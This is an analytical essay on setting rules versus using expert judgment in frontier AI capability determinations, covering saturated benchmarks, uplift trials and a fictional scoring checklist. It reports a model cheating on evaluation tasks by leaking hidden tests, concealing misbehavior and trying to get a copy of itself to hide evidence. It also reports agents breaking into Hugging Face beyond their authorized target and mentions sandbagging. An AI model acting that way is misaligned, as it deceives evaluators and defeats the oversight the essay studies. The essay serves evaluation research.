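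Another advantage is that outsiders can criticize an explicit rule. Anyone can ask why Anthropic chose 0.6 as its rule-out cut-off for AI research, whereas METR needed access to the staff survey to find its flaws. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues for much the same reason that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. But numbers can make a guess look more objective than it is. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* says that forecasts of AI risk have so many adjustable parameters that forecasters can get almost any result, and raises the concern that evaluations will end up "laundering vibes into credible-sounding headline numbers". It recommends keeping each evaluation as simple as possible. Equal weights would help because they leave the designer fewer numbers to choose.

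### When a rule is consistently wrong

A rule may lead everyone to the same wrong answer. *Not Self-Decidable* compares this to psychiatry, which responded to poor agreement between clinicians by writing explicit diagnostic criteria and structured interviews. Critics say that diagnoses could then be reliable (clinicians agree on them) without being valid (they correspond to a real condition). Agreement was also disappointing in field trials of the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, where six diagnoses scored between 0.20 and 0.39 and three scored below 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

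In the lens model, a bad rule can predict worse than an inconsistent judge, even if the rule is applied perfectly consistently. The judge in the earlier worked example weighed the cues almost correctly (G was .9) but inconsistently, and had a validity of about .32. A perfectly consistent rule with a G of only .5 would have a validity of .25. Dawes's experiments suggest that G seldom falls this low when the cues are relevant and each is given the right sign. But his cues came from problems where researchers already knew what predicted the outcome, and a developer may have chosen the wrong tests.

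The objection is therefore strongest against a rule that rests on a few doubtful tests. It doesn't support holistic judgment based on the same tests, since an expert who relies on misleading scores will usually be misled too. Experts have an advantage only if they notice that the tests are misleading.

### Accurate predictions and good decisions

The remaining premise is that the more accurate method should make the decision. The economists Manski and Sheshinski (2023) dispute this for medicine in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*. One of their examples is a guideline that recommends routine surveillance for a woman if a risk tool estimates her five-year risk of invasive breast cancer at below 1.7 percent, and more aggressive care if the risk is higher. The tool counts her close relatives who have had breast cancer but ignores how old they were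 when they developed it, which her doctor may know.

A doctor who used this extra information perfectly could never do worse than the guideline. Real doctors make mistakes, so the better policy depends on how many they make and how much harm results. Suppose 100 women have the same score, routine surveillance is best for 80 of them, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If the guideline requires surveillance for everyone, 20 women get the wrong care. Letting doctors choose is better only if they choose correctly more than 80 percent of the time.

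Manski and Sheshinski accept that statistical predictions have generally beaten clinical ones, but they object that psychologists compared predictions of illness and left out the value of each result to the patient. Most of the studies also recorded yes-or-no predictions, which reveal little about the probability the clinician had in mind. If false positives and false negatives count equally, a "yes" means only that the clinician put the probability at one half or more.

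For a choice between two actions, an estimate matters only if it leads to the right one. In the AI case, let c be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary and m the net loss from leaving them out when the model is dangerous. Safeguards are the better choice when the probability of danger is above

p* = c / (c + m)

If c is 1 and m is 99, p* is 1 percent. Suppose the true probability is 20 percent. A rule that estimates 22 percent is far more accurate than an evaluator who estimates 60 percent, but both estimates lead to safeguards, so the rule's extra accuracy doesn't improve the decision. A second evaluator who estimates 0.5 percent is closer to the truth than the first, but would leave the safeguards out. That decision has an expected loss of 19.8, compared with 0.8 for applying them, so ranking the two evaluators by accuracy would put the one who makes the worse decision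 first.

A developer therefore also needs to know how much harm a capability would cause and how likely people are to use it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people would use a system after its release. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. A risk threshold could, for example, limit how much an AI system may raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime.

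Manski's objection is weaker when the decision-maker is an AI company. The doctor in the model wants the best result for the patient and fails only through error. A developer has a commercial interest in finding that its AI model is below the threshold, so extra information and discretion may not improve its decisions. Manski and Sheshinski don't favor discretion in general either. They think planners usually know too little to tell which policy is best, and they point to methods for choosing under uncertainty. One is to choose the action whose greatest possible regret is smallest. With the figures above, a developer would lose 1 by applying safeguards unnecessarily and 99 by wrongly leaving them out, so this method favors safeguards without any estimate of the probability. The result depends on those assumed figures, which someone has to defend.

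### Judgments that rest on well-tested theory

In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl made an exception for judgments that rest on well-tested theory. A theory can cover a situation with no past cases to count. An engineer, for example, can calculate whether a new bridge will carry a truck without data on earlier crossings.

AI developers have no comparable theory of their models. According to *Declare and Justify*, specific capabilities emerge in training rather than by design, and developers don't know which ones a system has until they test it, "and sometimes not even then". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called predicting a new model's capabilities a "fun guessing game".

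The exception can still apply to individual steps of a threat. A virologist may be able to see that a protocol omits an essential step, and a programmer may be able to prove that an attack needs information the target never reveals. Other experts can check such claims without statistics. But the determination often depends on how many people would get through every step with a model's help, and no well-tested theory predicts that.

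Being able to explain an event doesn't guarantee being able to predict the next one. Dawes and colleagues point out that people who look back from an outcome can nearly always find causes for it, but don't see the many cases in which the same causes led to something else. Detailed stories therefore seem more reliable than they are, and experts may be tempted to treat a detailed story about an attacker as if it were a theory.

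### Nearer outcomes that could serve as a test

Developers could check their judgments against something that happens sooner than a catastrophe, and more often. Each candidate has a weakness.

| Substitute outcome | What it would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Result of an uplift trial | How much the model helps people with a harmless version of the task | Slow, and volunteers differ from attackers |
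| Result of a simulated attack | Whether testers can carry out a whole scenario with the model | Safety limits make it less realistic |
| Later success with better tools | Whether the developer wrongly cleared the model | Reveals only one kind of mistake |
| Attacks on software that its makers confirm | Whether the model can find and exploit real flaws | Covers only cybersecurity |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) also calls for realistic scenarios and enough statistical power to detect real effects. Power is a serious problem. In the biology trial, 6.6 percent of the novices without AI completed all three tasks. A trial would need about 640 people to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Developers could get more information from smaller trials if they also recorded which steps each person completed. A trial with ten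 steps and four models would produce 40 success rates to predict, although they wouldn't be fully independent.

Before each trial, evaluators who had worked with the models could record their predictions for every step, while someone else applied a fixed rule, such as an equally weighted sum of test scores, to the same evidence. Afterward, the developer could compare the evaluators' errors with the rule's, as Meehl proposed. With enough trials, researchers could also fit the rule's weights and cut-off to the results. The rule would then be actuarial, but only for predicting trial results, and researchers would still have to argue from those results to real attacks.

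Developers would have to test some models that they had already judged harmless. If they tested only the models they were worried about, they would repeat the gap in the bail data on detained defendants and would never find a dangerous model that both the experts and the rule had cleared.

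## What experts add when tests are new or saturated

Until developers have run enough trials to fit such a rule, they have to rely on tests whose results are hard to interpret. Some are so easy that nearly all current models pass, and others are so new that nobody knows how their scores relate to harm. In several cases from 2026, applying a fixed rule to the published score could have led to a misleading conclusion, and people found the problem by looking at how the model got its score.

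### The arithmetic of saturation

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model is above a capability threshold. It gives the model a test that every model above the threshold would pass, as would 95 percent of the models below it. Out of 1,000 such models, all 100 above the threshold would pass, and so would 855 of the 900 below it. If the new model passes, the probability that it is above the threshold rises from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent (100 out of 955).

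The same calculation works for any test. Let π be the probability before the test, a the share of models above the threshold that pass, and b the share below it that pass. After a pass, the probability is

πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

With π at 10 percent and a at 100 percent, the result depends entirely on b:

| Models below the threshold that pass | Probability that a model is above it after a pass |
|---|---|
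| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 10.5% |

Failing the saturated test would still be informative, since no model above the threshold fails it, but few models fail. Adding more saturated tests doesn't help much. Passing five of them, even if they were independent, would raise the probability that a model is above the threshold only to about 12.6 percent. This is why the suite that Opus 4.6 saturated helped Anthropic so little.

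A computer can detect one kind of saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a test divided by the gap's standard error. The index is close to 1 when noise could explain the gap and close to 0 when it couldn't. If the best model scores 98 percent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 96 percent, the index is about .87, which counts as high saturation. Of the 60 language model tests in the study, 29 had an index of at least .7. Keeping the questions private didn't seem to prevent saturation, though only four of the tests were private.

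The index measures whether the best models are hard to tell apart, not whether a test separates models above a danger threshold from those below it. If the top five models all score 40 percent, the index is high even though a better model could score much higher. And a test can distinguish the top five when all of them are far above the threshold. The index also sorts tests into five saturation categories, and a test's category depends on how the formula calculates uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of the tests changed little, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category.

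### Tests that nobody has checked against harm

A new test usually separates models well because their scores are still spread out. But nobody knows which row of the table applies to it, so a pass might mean a 69 percent chance that the model is above the threshold or only 10.5 percent. Finding out would require models already known to be above or below the threshold.

Developers have to rely on experts' beliefs instead. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model has a skill that experts think would remove an obstacle to severe harm. For instance, if experts believe novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work. A high score is worrying only if the experts have identified the right obstacle, and developers can't tell from the scores whether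 they have.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to count cheating

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended mainly on how METR treated these attempts.

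| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR can measure reliably |

Anyone who followed the standard rule of counting cheating attempts as failures would have stopped at 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the rule can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why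 the interval is so wide.

The forum proposal to halt AI research at a time horizon of two months, or about 350 working hours, would have faced the same difficulty. By METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was far below that limit. If cheating counted as success, the estimate was "over 270 hours", which could be above or below it.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

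METR's most useful contribution was finding the cheating and showing how much the answer depended on it. The judgment that replaced the measurement is harder to check, partly because some of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model METR was testing. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that it didn't change any conclusions in response. A formula can extend a trend, so experts weren't essential to that part.

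### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, which puzzled OpenAI's staff because the model had finished commercial video games. They read some of its attempts to find out why, as OpenAI describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

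They traced much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another that summarizes a long record instead of cutting it. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

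The difference was even larger for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organization that runs the test, gives results for its own standard harness and for one that uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
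| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under a rule with an 80 percent cut-off, the same model would fall below it in one column and above it in the other. ARC Prize considers both columns legitimate because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A capability determination should normally use the higher figure, since attackers may have those tools too.

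The two conditions are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 percent for Astra with 7.8 percent for Sol used a different harness for each model, and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol scored 7.8 percent.

ARC Prize's designers also wrongly expected AI models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models solved. In the harness with OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

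### Faulty tests of programming

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of automated tests. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that progress was slowing and that models still couldn't solve about a fifth of the problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function name that the problem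 description didn't mention. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

These figures imply about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the whole test. If nobody could solve them, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, so the best models would already have been near the maximum. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen related material in training. All the models OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. The faulty tests lowered the scores and the leaked answers raised them, so it was no longer clear what the scores measured. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

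OpenAI audited only problems that its model had trouble with, so it mostly found reasons to think models were better than their scores. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looked at solutions that had passed. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the developers' decisions. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on the models' ability, because the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

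Experts can therefore raise or lower a score depending on which answers they choose to check. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 problems, but half of the answers marked as passes are unacceptable and half of those marked as failures are correct. Its true score is 50. Experts who check only the failures will report 80, and those who check only the passes will report 30.

Switching to another test didn't solve the problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. The best score had reached 80.3 percent, so models must have been passing some of the broken problems.

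### A biology trial with several answers

The trial of 153 novices, whose results forecasters overestimated, shows how much a conclusion can depend on the chosen measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave participants 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The AI models had no safety filters, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

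| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main measure, chosen in advance) | 6.6% | 5.2% | No significant difference (P = .759) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | Just short of significance (P = .059) |
| Cell culture, participants who attended regularly | 62.5% | 79.7% | Significant (P = .025) |
| A typical task, from a model fitted afterward | – | – | 1.42 times as likely to succeed with AI (.74 to 2.62) |
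| Progress through 22 steps | – | – | AI group ahead on 21 |

A developer whose rule used the main measure would have concluded that the trial found no uplift, while one whose rule used regular participants' success at cell culture would have concluded that AI helped. The researchers chose the main measure before seeing the results, so they couldn't have picked it for the answer it gave. But so few people completed all three tasks that the measure provides little information. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would be a mistake to treat the result as ruling out uplift.

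The other measures use more of the data, but each has a weakness. The 21 steps aren't independent evidence, since a person who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. The significant result for cell culture leaves out people who stopped attending and is one of several comparisons. The estimate of 1.42 comes from an analysis that the researchers added because completion was so rare, and its interval is consistent with no effect. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation of all the results, but they don't establish one.

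Chat records helped explain the pattern. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the DNA task the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. These details suggest that newer models or better-trained users might do better, which readers couldn't infer from the 5.2 percent success rate. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models.

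The experts had expected cell culture to be one of the obstacles because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. A bottleneck assessment built around cell culture would have tested for help that many novices didn't need.

### Which expert tasks can become rules

In these cases, experts mostly did work other than combining scores into a verdict, such as discovering problems. They or others could then often write a rule to handle the same problem the next time.

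| Expert's task | Example | What a rule can take over | What still needs an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing cues | Which laboratory steps to count | A fixed list, with the direction of each cue | Deciding what stands between a user and serious harm |
| Drawing out a model's full ability | Settings for ARC-AGI-3 | Using every setting known to help | Finding the next one |
| Reading transcripts | GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating | Searching for known kinds of cheating and scoring them consistently | Recognizing a new kind |
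| Finding broken tests | SWE-bench Verified and Pro | Flagging most suspect problems | Settling disputed cases and finding faults the software misses |
| Spotting a route to harm that no test covers | The Hugging Face break-in | Testing for that route in later models | Thinking of it, or noticing it when it happens |

Finding broken tests is the most automated of the experts' tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter picked out 286 suspect problems. AI agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. Engineers who reviewed the same problems classed 249 as broken. The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74 percent of the cases that the agents had flagged, but the engineers found more than twice as many problems whose tests were too easy to pass. When a benchmark is used to judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold, missing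 tests that are too easy would overstate the model's ability, and missing tests that reject correct work would make the model look safer than it is.

METR had already turned part of an overall judgment into a checklist. In its *Research Update* (2025), reviewers decided whether a programmer could use an AI agent's code without substantial extra work, and recorded five kinds of failure, including missing functions, too few tests and poor documentation. With enough reviewed examples, a formula could combine these ratings, as one did for Einhorn's pathologists. The study had only 18 tasks from two projects, according to the forum post *METR Research Update*, so it provides useful cues but not enough data to weight them.

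Rules can capture only part of the work of drawing out a model's ability. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, so later models will benefit automatically from what OpenAI's staff noticed. But no rule can establish that the search for better settings is complete. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the best a model can do. When the concern is misuse, evaluators need only get more out of the model than attackers would. They can gain an advantage by using versions of the model without safety training, or by training it further on dangerous tasks, but only if attackers can't steal the model and do the same.

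The last task in the table is the hardest to hand over to a rule, because nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Afterward, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI can now apply this test to every model by rule. But the test is new, and nobody has measured how well a perfect score predicts behavior outside the test.

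### When experts explain away alarming results

Experts can distrust a score for bad reasons as well as good ones. METR had good reasons to doubt the estimate of more than 270 hours, which rested on cheating and was beyond the range of the tasks. But very capable models will often score outside the range in which a test is reliable. If evaluators set those results aside and rely on the earlier trend, they will be slow to notice a model that breaks it.

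METR also called it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehavior by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated, concealed misbehavior and, in one incident, tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR reasoned that more serious tendencies would probably have come to light too. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is coherent, and METR supported it with specific facts, such as OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. But outsiders need to know in advance what observation would make METR conclude that a model is dangerous, since it may find a lack of misbehavior more worrying than misbehavior that is detected.

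The timing of an explanation helps separate a fair interpretation from an excuse. When ARC Prize launched its test, it said that saturating it would not prove artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It therefore didn't change its standard when it declined to accept Astra's 99.9 percent as proof. By contrast, Anthropic's reasons for clearing Opus 4.6 after it passed the 0.6 cut-off depended heavily on a survey in which some staff changed their answers.

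Incentives can also affect which results experts investigate. OpenAI looked closely at its model's ARC-AGI-3 score because it was embarrassingly low, and found that the software was at fault. A low score on a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is convenient for the developer, who then has less reason to read failed attempts for signs that the setup held the model back. An outside evaluator may have more reason to look, but needs access to the transcripts.

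Experts can reduce this bias by judging a test before they know whom their verdict will help. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers assessed each problem from its description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis or the model's attempt. They could still misjudge a problem, but the model's performance couldn't influence their first opinion.

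## How a rule-based determination could be built

Outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, they objected that the determination "inordinately depends" on slow, subjective evaluations by a few experts. A developer that wants to rely less on such evaluations has to write down how the results will determine the verdict before it sees them. The table lists ways of doing this, roughly from most to least mechanical.

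| Design | What the developer needs beforehand | What people decide after seeing the results |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | One trustworthy measure | Nothing |
| Alert level below the threshold | A measure that rises before the danger arrives | Whether the model has reached the threshold itself |
| Equally weighted checklist | Several cues with known directions | Nothing, unless the rule allows overrides |
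| Formula fitted to evaluators' past calls | Many recorded calls | Nothing, unless the rule allows overrides |
| Separate scored assessments | A list of questions and people to answer each one | The verdict |

### Cut-offs and alert levels

With a single cut-off, anyone who has the score can work out the verdict, but no other evidence can offset a fault in the measure. The rule also has to specify much more than one number. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how it counted cheating, so a cut-off of 100 hours would mean little unless the rule specified how to count it. The rule would also have to specify the supporting software, the number of attempts, and which end of the margin of error to compare with the cut-off.

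An alert level, like Google's, triggers a planned response rather than a verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that without alert levels, evaluators will lean toward finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, even if everyone acts in good faith. To show that a model has reached CB-2, they need evidence that it can help with nearly every stage of developing a weapon, which nobody can ethically test. To conclude that it hasn't, they need only point to one step that is missing or uncertain. An alert level can depend on something the developer can measure, such as how long volunteers take to finish a task with the model or how much a person has to correct its work. Once a model passes that level, the developer has to justify not adding safeguards.

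The alert has to come early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose a measured ability doubles every four months, and a developer tests every two months and needs another four to prepare safeguards. In those six months the ability could grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The alert level should therefore be about 35 percent of the threshold, or lower if the measurement is noisy.

### Checklists, and why fitted weights need outcomes

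A checklist combines several cues, so a fault in one of them does less damage. In the simplest version, each cue is worth one point. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, describe a way to find better weights while keeping the checklist short enough to use without a computer. They call it select-regress-and-round:

1. **Select.** Start with no cues, add the one that most improves the fit to the recorded outcomes, and repeat until the checklist has the desired number of cues.
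2. **Regress.** Fit a formula that estimates the probability of the outcome from those cues, with a penalty that shrinks weak weights toward zero.
3. **Round.** Rescale the weights so that the largest has a chosen size, such as 3, and round each to the nearest whole number.

For example, fitted weights of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3 can be rescaled to 3, 1.75 and −0.75, then rounded to 3, 2 and −1.

The main example is bail decisions for people charged with nonviolent offenses. The checklist uses only age and the number of earlier failures to appear in court, both already known to be strong predictors.

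| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or older | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

Under one version of the rule, the court releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points and sets bail for everyone else. It would release a 35-year-old who has missed court twice (10 points) but set bail for a 23-year-old who has missed it once (12 points). Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84 percent of defendants, compared with the judges' 69 percent, and raise the rate of missed court dates only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. A much more complex model that used 64 pieces of information did almost no better.

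The method also worked reasonably well on 22 public datasets, which covered problems such as diagnosing disease and predicting bankruptcy. With at most five cues and whole-number weights from −3 to 3, the checklists had an average discrimination of .87, where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best complex method reached .92 using all the cues, an average of 38 per dataset.

The fitting step requires recorded outcomes. A regression finds the weights that make those outcomes most likely, so without them there is no basis for preferring one set of weights to another. Selecting cues by how much they improve the fit requires outcomes for the same reason.

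Even Jung and colleagues had only some of the outcomes they needed for their bail study, because nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. They fitted the checklist to defendants whom judges had released without bail. To estimate how it would work for everyone, they assumed that released and detained defendants with the same recorded facts would behave alike. They then tested how much an unrecorded trait could change the estimates. A trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of missing court typically moved them by only half a percentage point. The researchers could run this test because they had outcomes for a large share of 165,000 cases. An AI developer has no comparable set of cases with known outcomes, so it has to choose the weights itself, and equal weights are the easiest to defend.

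### Formulas that copy evaluators

A developer could also fit the formula to its evaluators' conclusions, as Goldberg did with his clinicians. The regression would then predict whether the evaluators judged that the model had reached the threshold, instead of predicting the outcome. The resulting checklist would apply the evaluators' usual reasoning more consistently than they do.

A company that makes only a few determinations a year won't have enough of them to fit such a formula. It could collect more judgments by writing, say, 100 fictional sets of test results and asking each evaluator to judge every set independently. Because the evaluators would see only summaries, the formula would leave out anything they learn from working with a model.

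Goldfarb and colleagues similarly build automated judges to reproduce experts' ratings of AI answers about the news. They settle the written standards first, then adjust only the judge until it agrees with the experts. They use a language model only for steps that need judgment and add up the scores with ordinary code, which others can audit. Their judge of political neutrality scored .86 for agreement with the experts' consensus, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a formula that copies evaluators will also copy any error they share, such as giving too much weight to the same biology test.

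### Scored assessments before a verdict

The least mechanical design leaves the verdict to people but controls how they reach it. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes a "mediating assessments protocol" for decisions such as whether to buy a company. The decision-makers first list a handful of questions that matter. They then have each one rated separately and numerically, using only the evidence for that question and ignoring how important the question is. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the ratings are available.

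The idea comes from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman found that interviewers' overall impressions of Israeli army recruits poorly predicted how the recruits would do. He had the interviewers rate six traits separately, and a simple average of the ratings predicted performance better than the impressions had. Intuitive judgments that the interviewers made after rating the traits were also useful, and combining them with the average gave the best predictions.

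One group could rate how well an AI model plans an experiment, another how well it finds its own mistakes, and a third how much it helps a beginner, with no group seeing the others' ratings. One impressive demonstration would then be less likely to influence all the ratings. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony also suggest comparing each case with named earlier ones instead of using words like "strong". An evaluator might rank a new model's plans among those of the last ten models, although the ranking can't show whether any of the ten was dangerous.

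They advise against explicit weights, partly because the importance of a fact can depend on other facts, and partly because executives reject a method that leaves no room for intuition. The second reason is grounds to expect resistance, not evidence that unweighted verdicts are more accurate. They recommend evaluating "make-or-break" questions first instead. In a capability determination, a realistic trial in which beginners completed the whole task with the model's help could be enough on its own to settle the determination.

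The army could check its ratings against how the recruits turned out. The evidence for the protocol in business decisions is much weaker. A venture capital firm that adopted it believes it has made some better investments, but it won't have the numbers for years.

### How sure a developer must be before it acts

Except where people simply vote on a verdict, these designs need a cut-off, and where it belongs depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. The formula given earlier for when safeguards are worthwhile applies here too, and it follows from comparing two expected losses. If p is the probability that the model has reached the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)F and not acting has one of pM. Acting is therefore the better choice when

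p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, this action point is 5 percent.

M is the expected loss that the safeguards would have prevented, not the total damage from an attack, so it is smaller if few people would attempt an attack or if the safeguards would often fail. F includes lost sales and the legitimate research that the safeguards block. A company that looked only at its own accounts would probably set M too low, since most of the victims would be outsiders.

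A low action point determines what the evidence has to show. The lowest possible answer in Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 covered everything under 50 percent, so the survey could not have shown whether the probability was below an action point of 5 percent. With that action point, a developer that starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that its model is above the threshold needs evidence of safety before it can leave the safeguards out. A reassuring result is enough only if models above the threshold would produce it less than about half as often as models below it (9/19, or 47 percent).

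### A fictional case

This case is fictional. A developer wants to know whether a new model could guide someone with ordinary scientific training through a dangerous biology project. It considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so its action point is 5 percent.

The developer chooses five cues, and a model gets one safety mark for each cue whose result points toward safety. A missing, broken or saturated test earns no mark. Before testing, the developer's experts separately write down, for each possible total, how likely a model with that total is to be above the threshold. Their median answers are 1 percent for five marks, 3 percent for four and 9 percent for three. The developer therefore decides to treat any model with fewer than four marks as having reached the threshold.

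| Cue | Condition for a safety mark | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written troubleshooting questions | Below the typical specialist's score, on a test that isn't saturated | 97 percent, like the last four models | 0 |
| Steps that volunteers complete in an uplift trial | Whole margin of error below twice the internet-only rate | 1.2 times, with a margin from 0.9 to 1.6 | 1 |
| Project plans written with the model | No plan above 5 out of 10 from graders who don't know who wrote it | Best plan scored 4 | 1 |
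| Simulated laboratory tasks that the model does alone | Fewer than 20 percent completed | 11 percent | 1 |
| Two-week attempt by outside specialists to get a full protocol | No complete protocol | One complete protocol, after they corrected an error | 0 |

The total is three, so the developer applies its safeguards.

The verdict depends on the saturated test. The model gets no mark for scoring 97 percent, since a result that dangerous and harmless models both produce is no evidence of safety. Giving it a mark because harmless models also score 97 percent would raise the total to four and clear the model. Under this rule, a harmless model loses a mark only because the test is too easy, which gives the developer a reason to replace the test.

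The developer allows overrides only toward caution. For instance, if a reviewer finds signs in the transcripts that the model was deliberately underperforming, the developer can treat the model as above the threshold even with five marks. The reviewer has to write down the fact behind the override so that the developer can later count how often that kind of fact proved important.

### If overrides run both ways

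Suppose the developer also allows overrides toward a finding of "not reached". Its biologists point out that the outside specialists corrected an error in the protocol that an ordinary user would have missed, and argue that the fifth cue therefore shouldn't count against the model. Management agrees and changes the verdict, and the model goes on sale without the extra safeguards.

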